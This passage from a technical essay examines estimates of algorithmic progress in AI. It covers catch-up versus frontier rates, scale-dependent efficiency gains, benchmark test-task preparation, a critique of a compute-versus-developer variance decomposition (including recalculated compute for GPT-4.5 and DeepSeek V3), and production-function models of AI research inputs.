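| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training loss of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Rosetta Stone, capability frontier | Recipes of the most capable models, with k from families | 6-fold |
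| Rosetta Stone, recipe-quality frontier | Recipes of the most efficient models, with k from families | 9-fold |
| Rosetta Stone, fixed capability | Ever cheaper models within a narrow band of capability | 2- to 400-fold, median 10-fold |
| MIRI, median | Ever cheaper models at a fixed capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60-fold |

MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from *catch-up* progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can copy published methods or train on the output of a stronger model, which frontier developers don't have.

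The way researchers select models also raises the catch-up rate. The first developer to reach a new level has often used a great deal of compute, and later models are included in the series because they used little. Suppose that methods do not improve and that ten equally capable models come out over a year. Suppose also that the logarithm of their recorded compute is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The lowest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the record for least compute would fall by 0.77 orders of magnitude, or about sixfold, without any improvement in methods.

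Short intervals make this worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The Rosetta Stone paper notes that a careless analyst could convert this into a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. The concern about series that start with models like Grok also comes up in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The reply there is that capability levels without the disputed models still show falls of 17- to 26-fold a year.

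The benchmark data behind the Rosetta Stone estimates allow a rough check on how much the definition matters, because the team applied several definitions to the same models. Switching from the capability frontier to fixed levels of capability raised the central estimate from 6-fold to 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30 per cent of the distance from 3-fold to 16-fold and 17 per cent of the distance from 3-fold to 60-fold. The comparison is crude, since the fixed-capability estimates run from 2-fold to 400-fold and some of the series have as few as six models. Still, the switch to fixed levels probably explains less than half of the gap. The choice between a median and a weighted average explains 44 per cent of the distance from 3-fold to 60-fold.

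Post-training is another part of the explanation. The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, whereas MIRI scores finished models, including those trained to reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that gain came over two years, it alone would raise the annual figure from 3-fold to between 9-fold and 10-fold. Reasoning models use more compute to answer, however, which offsets part of this saving in training compute.

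The two studies also cover different years. The Rosetta Stone paper finds that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. With k at 0.168 and compute growing 5.6-fold a year throughout, the formula above gives algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year before the break and 11-fold after it. The break may be due to chance, since the same test detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated series that had none.

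Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed in the discussion that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. Readers also objected that 60-fold is too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. The post's author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI warns that estimates of this kind could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

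Forecasting how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model requires a catch-up rate, while estimating how much better the best model will be next year on a given amount of compute requires the frontier rate. Using the 60-fold catch-up rate for the second estimate would imply a gain at fixed compute of 0.168 × ln 60, or 0.69 capability units a year. Frontier capability actually rose by only 0.55 units, even though compute also grew several-fold.

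### Gains that grow with scale

All these rates are based on the assumption that better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale, so a recipe that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

They first took a small transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation method or optimiser, with an older version. Most of the newer versions reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors, including the one for moving from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Combining estimates from separate papers is therefore likely to overstate progress.

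They then trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above the irreducible floor. The exponent on compute was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer without the main improvements made after 2017, and 0.067 for an LSTM. The two transformers' exponents are nearly equal, so the later improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

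The LSTM's line is shallower, and its disadvantage grows with compute. For an LSTM to match the loss of a transformer trained with compute C, its own compute has to grow as

$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{0.093/0.067} = C^{1.39}$$

When the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase 24-fold to match its loss, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. The advantage was 7.9-fold when the loss was 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold when it was 2.5 above. Extending the lines to 2017 compute budgets gives a 77-fold advantage. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold for the change from LSTMs to transformers, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

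Training models on more text relative to their size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of following Kaplan and colleagues' rule also produced a gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules by using each to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, then calculating the loss with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. As budgets grow, the benefit of the newer rule first shrinks and then increases, reaching 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

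Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they reconstruct for 2023, on a log scale. At 2023's compute, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. Algorithms therefore could not have improved 3-fold a year for small and large developers alike.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with the same methods but more compute each time, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2-fold. Both measurements are correct. The rate has a fixed value only if the compute saving is the same at all scales. Otherwise, one has to state the amount of compute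 and the older method.

A gain of this kind changes the regression's slope k as well as its intercept b. To allow for this, the regression needs a term for compute multiplied by date, or a separate slope for each architecture. Without one, the date coefficient depends on how much compute the models in the sample used, and it will be wrong for much larger or smaller models.

Published data seem too limited to show which kind of progress occurred. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out models about as well as their preferred version, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 in both cases. They calculated the 22,000-fold gain by extrapolating their halving time from 2014 to 2023, and they warn that this ignores scale. They observe no gain that large, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges that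 progress might change k, but its data included too few frontier models of different sizes to check.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of compute from that of time, though so far only at small scale. The largest transformers in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the fitted lines to about 60,000 times that compute. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25 per cent smaller or larger than estimated, with the curves held to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360 falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have put little effort into scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings at each size might narrow the gap. The transformer's advantage grew within the measured range, so the direction of the result seems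 fairly secure, but the total should carry little weight.

### Training on the test task

Newer models may also score better at a given compute because their developers prepared them for the kind of question used in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results in small trials. Both are ordinary practice, and reports on models from late 2023 onwards increasingly describe them. They differ from cheating, in which the training text includes the test questions themselves.

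Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been through pre-training only, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then regressed accuracy on compute and on whether a model was newer than November 2023:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \max(0,\, \log C - c) + \theta \cdot \text{newer} + r + \varepsilon$$

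Here r is the score from guessing and c is the log compute below which models do no better than guessing. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, they gave every model the same preparation, fine-tuning it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and on about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with pre-training. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points. When they repeated the regression, θ was 0.5 points on both tests and no longer statistically significant. Equal preparation had removed 93 per cent of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and 97 per cent on GSM8K. Compute also predicted the scores better, with R² rising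 from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K.

That result alone doesn't rule out that the fine-tuning hid some other difference between old and new models. The team therefore tried to recreate the newer models' advantage using only older models, by fine-tuning copies of them on the same exercises. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger gaps than those between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups again reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

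The team also looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, where a model's answer is usually the ending to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options and requires a letter as the answer. Memorising the questions should have helped newer models in either format, so they had probably learned how to handle multiple-choice questions instead.

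In the equation at the start of this section, m includes test preparation. A regression on raw scores would attribute nearly all of the newer models' advantage to better methods, and someone could then report that advantage as a yearly saving in compute. This is fair for predicting scores on similar tests, but misleading about work unlike those tests.

König and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the question from how pre-training affects capability to how well a model adapts to the test task. Suppose that newer training text taught models to reason through several steps of arithmetic, and that the 600,000 exercises taught the older models the same skill. The two groups would then score equally, although the newer models were better at mathematics before fine-tuning. The format experiment partly answers this objection for multiple-choice questions, because it changed only how the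 questions were presented. It does not answer the objection for GSM8K, where the exercises teach mathematics as well as a format.

The result also depends on which exercises are used for fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one base model on different sets of reasoning exercises gives substantially different scores. It also reports that the official training questions for MMLU mainly practise reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning at test time to familiarise each model with the task, which requires no training set.

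Estimates from combined capability scores could contain the same bias. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing benchmarks from 2024 or later on which leading laboratories publish results with those on which they do not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. This makes heavy tuning to particular benchmarks less likely, but it does not rule out broader preparation, because practice at answering multiple-choice questions would raise scores in both groups.

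## Comparing models from different developers

Controlling for release date removes only the improvements that developers share. A company with better data or more skilled engineers than its rivals will still get higher scores from the same compute. If such companies also train the largest models, a regression that ignores who made each model attributes part of this advantage to scale.

Mertens and colleagues call this company advantage "secret sauce" and try to measure it. They find that it matters a good deal for small models, but that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short public summary, repeats this figure. The figure depends heavily on the compute recorded for two or three models, and their paper gives enough detail to calculate how much.

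### The data and the developer effects

Most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested openly released models under uniform conditions. The team added 87 models, some proprietary, from a leaderboard kept by the makers of MMLU-Pro. They corrected all scores for guessing and calculated compute as 6ND. The leaderboards don't give the number of training tokens (D), so the team collected it by hand from model pages and papers, and used outside estimates for 16 models.

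The regression relates the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score to log compute, with an effect for each period and each developer. The three periods end in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba (for its Qwen models), Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia each have a separate effect, and together they made 122 of the models. The developers of the other 687 are grouped as small, medium or large by the average compute of their models, and each group shares one effect. So for 85 per cent of the sample, the regression still compares different developers with one another, which fixed effects are supposed to prevent. Because the groups are based on compute, their effects can also absorb some of the variation that the slope should capture.

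### Dividing up the variance

Compute, period and developer together account for 53 per cent of the variance in log-odds. Their individual contributions are hard to separate because later models and models from rich companies also tend to have more compute. To estimate them, Mertens and colleagues use a *Shapley decomposition*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They add the variables to the regression in every possible order, record how much each one raises the R² when it enters, and average over the orders.

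In a hypothetical regression with two variables, compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.30, and both together give 0.50. Compute adds 0.40 if it enters first and 0.20 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.30. Developer adds 0.30 or 0.10, so its share is 0.20. Either variable could account for the overlapping 0.20, which the averaging splits evenly regardless of the true cause.

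Compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variance in the full sample and 45 per cent among the ten major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14 to 34 per cent and periods for 3 to 10 per cent, leaving 32 to 47 per cent unexplained. These shares depend on how much the models in a sample differ. With a wider range of compute, the share of compute would rise even if the slope stayed the same. The 32 per cent is therefore compatible with the 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier, which describes the makeup of individual top models rather than the differences among all models.

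### Converting an effect into compute

A period effect of 0.692 log-odds means little by itself. The team therefore asks what multiple of compute, M, would have raised a score by the same amount. With β as the slope on log compute and δ as the period effect,

$$\beta \log_{10} C + \delta = \beta \log_{10}(MC) \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 10^{\delta/\beta}$$

The same conversion works for developer effects and residuals. The table applies it to the effect of the last period relative to the first, using the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues publish for four samples. The intervals are approximate and treat the errors in the two coefficients as unrelated.

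| Sample | Slope β | Period effect δ | Shared progress M | 95% interval for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold | 2 to 25 |
| Major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold | 0.7 to 7 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold | 0.2 to 12 |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold | 2 to 1,300 |

Mertens and colleagues highlight the 7.5-fold gain, which mostly describes developers outside the top ten. For major developers as a group, the gain is 2.2-fold, and the data are consistent with no progress. The confidence intervals for these estimates are probably too narrow, because the usual formulas work poorly with so few developers.

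The jump from 1.7-fold to 51-fold comes from two moderate changes in an exponent. Among the larger models, shared progress would be 3.6-fold if only the slope changed between the two halves, and 5.4-fold if only the period effect changed. The difference between the two period effects is no larger than its standard error, so these data can't establish that methods improved faster for large models.

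The timing is also odd, because in the full sample the effect for the middle period (0.702) is slightly higher than the effect for the last one (0.692). Taken literally, these estimates imply that developers made all their shared progress by the first half of 2024 and none afterwards. Test preparation could explain this, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the advantage of newer models in those released after November 2023, soon after the middle period begins. A change in the kind of model that people submitted to the leaderboard might also explain it.

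### Why larger models have a lower slope

The slope falls from 1.10 to 0.47, a drop of more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Part of the drop could come from the log-odds scale, on which the trend can flatten at high compute even when loss follows a smooth power law.

Errors in the compute figures could also explain the lower slope. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half, and they publish little about their training. Random error flattens a slope, but it would reduce this one from 1.10 to 0.47 only if the variance of the errors were about a third larger than the variance of true log compute, after controlling for period and developer. That seems too large for random error alone. An error that grows with scale would flatten the slope more easily, and there is good evidence of one.

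It is also possible that extra compute really helps large models less than small ones. In that case, the average slope of 0.789 overstates how much scale has improved frontier models.

### Where the 80 to 90 per cent comes from

For the frontier result, the team compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Corrected for guessing, the models' scores are 30.2 and 84.6 per cent. The team then added up the terms of the equation for each model and calculated the share that comes from compute, which rose from 77 to 88 per cent.

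These shares depend on the starting point chosen for compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The paper doesn't state its starting point, but its coefficients give 77 and 88 per cent if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 per cent with the same models and regression. It makes more sense to ask how much of the improvement between the two models came from compute, because the starting point then cancels out.

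The improvement is 2.54 log-odds. According to Mertens and colleagues, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while the model effects subtracted 1.3. So compute contributed more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 turned its compute into performance less efficiently than expected for an OpenAI model. Both conclusions depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

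### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

The study puts GPT-4.5's compute at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. The team took its estimates for large proprietary models from Alan D. Thompson's site, LifeArchitect.ai, and acknowledges that they are very uncertain.

Thompson (2026) says he combines prices, benchmark results, chip supply, news reports and private information from laboratories. The benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, so the regression's input may already contain part of its outcome. He gives a range of about a factor of two for parameters. Because he bases his first guess at the number of tokens on the parameter count, an error in parameters can carry over to tokens, and compute could be off by a factor of four. In his favour, he says he had estimated Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters before xAI's chief executive disclosed that number.

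Even a factor of four wouldn't make 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would need more than three years to perform 4 × 10²⁷ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.6 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion in total on research and training compute in 2024. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and that he did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

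The most likely explanation is that someone multiplied by the wrong parameter count. Thompson notes that the total and active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can differ by an order of magnitude, and only the active ones belong in 6ND. For GPT-4, *GPT 4*, another page on Thompson's site, lists 1.76 trillion total parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ from the hardware and the length of the run. *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, puts GPT-4's active parameters at about 200 billion, which gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ with the same 16 trillion tokens. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is too high by the same factor of eight or nine, the model used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range that the hardware allows.

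The next table recalculates the contribution of compute under several estimates, keeping the slope at 0.789 and Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 2 70B | Log-odds from compute | Share of the 2.54 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 5,000 | 2.92 | 115% |
| Hardware, high end | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 710 | 2.25 | 89% |
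| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 260 | 1.91 | 75% |
| Hardware, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 155 | 1.73 | 68% |
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 81 | 1.50 | 59% |

The hardware rows combine either both low values or both high values from Epoch AI, at 40 per cent utilisation. The tenfold estimate comes from the Interconnects post, and *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also suggests that OpenAI may have used ten times more computation than before. The last row deserves the least weight. Epoch AI inferred that figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it here is circular. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

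So compute probably accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain. It remains the largest factor, but better methods and data must now account for a meaningful part of the improvement at the frontier. GPT-4.5 also appears to use compute much more efficiently. With the study's compute figure, its score is 0.47 log-odds below what the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of that period and size, but with the hardware estimates it is 0.2 to 0.7 above.

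Keeping the slope fixed is a simplification. Changing one model out of 809 would hardly move it, but correcting every mixture-of-experts model would probably make it steeper, so compute would explain more of the gain. But the slope may be lower for large models. With the slope of 0.467 from the larger half of the models, compute would explain only 68 per cent of the gain even if GPT-4.5 had used the full 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

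### The check without outside estimates

Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about these figures and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. This removes GPT-4.5 and leaves DeepSeek V3 as the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2 per cent and recorded compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. They report that compute contributed 1.5 log-odds and conclude that scale remains the dominant source of progress at the frontier.

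The improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 is 1.84 log-odds, so by this calculation compute explains 81 per cent of it. (The paper's table gives a total of 2.5, which matches neither the two scores nor the sum of the listed contributions. It may be left over from the main analysis.)

But DeepSeek V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The recorded 10^25.8 matches the 6 × 10²⁵ that 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the parameters each token uses gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes several from China but not DeepSeek V3. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute contributed 0.49 log-odds, or about a quarter of the improvement.

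This correction matters more than the one for GPT-4.5, and it requires no guesswork because DeepSeek published all three numbers. The check therefore does not support the claim it was meant to support. A quarter is also a poor estimate of the role of scale in general, because DeepSeek V3 is known for being unusually cheap to train and any comparison between two models reflects the peculiarities of both.

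### What developer efficiency contains

The ten companies' estimated advantages over small developers range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. A developer effect includes anything that makes a company's models consistently better or worse than expected from their recorded compute, although Mertens and colleagues describe these differences as proprietary technology.

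Some of the measured difference between developers comes from miscounted compute. DeepSeek ranks last of the ten developers, which is surprising given its reputation for efficiency. The study overstates the compute of DeepSeek V3 by a factor of 18, and the figures for any other mixture-of-experts models from the company will have the same kind of error.

Phi-4's 60-fold advantage also depends partly on another developer's compute, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of the synthetic text that Microsoft used to train phi-4. Epoch AI estimates, again from benchmark scores, that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times phi-4's own 8 × 10²³. Adding all of it to phi-4's total would remove most of the advantage, but that would count too much, since OpenAI built GPT-4o for other purposes as well. Still, a rival without access to a model like GPT-4o could not have made phi-4 with the same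 compute. Microsoft also had to know what text to ask for, and the regression cannot separate the effect of that skill from the effect of GPT-4o's compute.

To show how efficiency has improved, the study follows the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15 per cent. The compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters, then briefly training the result with the larger model as its teacher. The Minitron figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than Flan-UL2 used. Only a company that already has the larger model would get the 50-fold saving.

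Fine-tuned models cause a different problem. The team found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the models on the leaderboard. A fine-tuned model generally gets its base model's token count, so many rows have the same recorded compute but different scores. If two versions of one base model score 30 and 60 per cent, the gap is 1.25 log-odds, which the conversion turns into a 39-fold difference in compute efficiency, although both versions came from the same pre-training run. The 41-fold spread among models from the same company may include many such differences.

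The team replies that adding the fine-tuning tokens made no difference to the results where it had both numbers. This settles how much compute fine-tuning takes, but not how much it can raise a score or which developer should get credit for a fine-tuned model. If a small developer fine-tunes one of Meta's models and the data list the small developer as its maker, Meta's work raises the baseline against which the regression compares Meta's models.

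The size of an effect also depends on the models in the sample. Nvidia is 94 times as efficient as Meta among the smaller half of models from major developers, but Meta is about 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia among the larger half. The second figure is 10 raised to the power of a 2.03 log-odds gap divided by a low slope of 0.467, and it is probably based on very few Nvidia models. OpenAI's advantage, about 10-fold in the full sample, has a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to over 500. The estimate for Microsoft looks far more precise, with a standard error of only 0.086, but clustering errors by developer is known to understate the uncertainty of an effect that belongs to a single developer.

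### Robustness tests

Apart from removing the 16 outside estimates, Mertens and colleagues mostly varied the equation. They tried curves that are steeper or flatter near the top of the scale, and replaced the three periods with quarters or with a smooth trend over months. They also added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers. None of this changed the results much, so they do not seem to depend on the exact form of the equation.

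Adding the ten reasoning models back to the sample made the frontier less dependent on scale but left the Shapley shares unchanged. The shares describe variance across more than 800 models, so ten models can hardly affect them, even though a single model can replace GPT-4.5 at the top. The Shapley shares are therefore a poor test of whether reasoning models change the conclusion about the frontier.

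The team also let the slope differ between periods, to see whether better methods raise the return on compute instead of adding the same amount at every scale. The slope was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. Neither increase is statistically significant. The test is weak, though, because the interval for the third period includes both a slope modestly lower than the first period's and one almost twice as steep.

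Finally, they repeated the whole analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share of frontier performance was 75 per cent in the first period and 73 per cent in the last. Shared progress rose to 11-fold, and the spread between models from the same company to 186-fold, which they take as a sign that some developers concentrated on mathematics. Using a second benchmark can show whether the findings are specific to MMLU-Pro, but it would not reveal errors in the compute figures, which are the same in both analyses.

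## Measuring the research inputs of AI laboratories

The regressions so far record better methods as an effect of time or of the developer. Laboratories find those methods through research, which takes researchers and *research compute*, the compute they spend on experiments. Economists describe the process with a production function for ideas:

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it improves. F combines research compute K and the number of researchers L into a single measure of research effort, and θ sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Companies rarely publish K or L, so every estimate of this equation uses proxies.

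### Stock, use and spending

A laboratory's stock of compute is the combined speed of its chips, in operations per second. Its yearly use is the number of operations those chips perform in a year, and its spending is what it pays to buy or rent them. A laboratory that doubles its chips halfway through a year ends the year with twice the stock but has used only 1.5 times as much compute as it would have without the new chips. If it then moves half its research chips to serving customers, the stock stays the same and research use halves. Stock and research use grow at the same rate only if the stock grows steadily and research keeps a constant share of it.

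Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure a stock. They divide each year's US investment in computers by that year's price of computing speed, which gives the new capacity I, and accumulate it with yearly depreciation δ:

$$K_t = (1-\delta_t)K_{t-1} + (1 - 0.5\,\delta_t)\,I_t$$

This covers all private computing in the United States. The team assumes that AI's share of it is constant, in which case it doesn't affect growth rates. To measure the number of researchers, they use census counts of computer systems analysts and computer scientists.

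They then assume that output is proportional to K^α L^(1−α). Fitting α directly would be unreliable, because managers buy more of both inputs when research is going well. They instead take α from national accounts, since in a competitive market each input's share of income equals its exponent. Payroll accounts for about 80 per cent of value added in US research and development services, so α is about 0.20. The stock of compute doubles about every two years, so with a constant number of researchers, output should double every ten years. Counts of AI papers and patents doubled at that rate.

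Benchmark performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing rose, citing Nvidia's revenue, which went from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. With an exponent of 0.20, a sixfold rise in the share multiplies output by only 1.4 over those twelve years. They note that the fit improves if K grows as fast as the training compute of individual milestone models, which doubled every six months. Output would then double every 2.5 years, but AI's share of all computing would have had to rise about 260,000-fold over the same period. Training compute per model is a poor proxy for the total stock when developers put a growing fraction of their chips into one run.

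Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use the compute of individual published models. They collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and measured each paper's contribution as its gain in the log-odds of accuracy over the baseline models of the time. To measure the researchers' input, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' earlier records. The network had to compress all the information about a paper's authors into one number, which the team used as the paper's human capital. This number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in the outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citation counts.

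In the pooled regressions, 1 per cent more compute is associated with a 0.15 to 0.18 per cent larger improvement, and 1 per cent more human capital is associated with a 0.28 to 0.30 per cent larger improvement. Compute's exponent is therefore 34 to 37 per cent of the sum of the two exponents. By comparison, equipment accounts for about 6 per cent of research spending in US academic science and engineering.

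The comparison depends on the scale of the human-capital score, which has no natural unit. Squaring every score would keep the ranking of teams but halve the score's exponent, raising compute's share from 34 to 51 per cent. The compute figures also cover only the published model, not the team's experiments. This omission doesn't affect the compute exponent if experiments use compute in proportion to the final model, but it does if teams with large models use relatively less for experiments.

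Both studies use a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 1, which implies that a laboratory can always make up for scarce compute by adding enough researchers. The elasticity matters most for predicting what happens if AI systems take over research work, because the supply of researchers could then grow much faster than the supply of chips.

### Compute per worker and relative prices

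Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to 25 laboratory-years, although the regression has 27.) They combine the inputs as

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight on compute. Let w be the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost adjusts its inputs until another dollar of wages is worth as much as another dollar of compute. The ratio of the two inputs' marginal products then equals the ratio of their prices:

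$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/\sigma} = \frac{w}{r}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives an equation that one can estimate without observing any algorithms:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With a separate intercept for each company, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises sixfold and spending on compute triples relative to spending on wages.

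The data on laboratories' research inputs are rough. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include product and operations staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where available and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Including non-research staff distorts the trend in compute per researcher only if their share of the headcount changes, because a constant share affects only the regression intercepts. If sales and support staff grew faster than research staff after ChatGPT's release, for example, compute per researcher rose faster than the data indicate.

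The equation also has no control for date. Nearly every year, compute got cheaper and laboratories used more of it per worker. They used more partly because they had more money and had learned that large models work, but the regression attributes the whole increase to price.

### Counting frontier-sized experiments

The raw-compute equation treats an operation as equally useful whatever the size of the latest models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, the useful unit is an experiment the size of a frontier training run. With T for the compute of such a run, a laboratory can afford

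$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

experiments. The factor x allows for learning from smaller ones: if results at a thousandth of full scale carry over reliably, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT/x. Putting E and its price into the earlier equation in place of K and r gives

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w\,x}{r\,T} + \sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

and substituting xK/T for E and rearranging gives

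$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \left[\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - (1-\sigma)\ln x\right]$$
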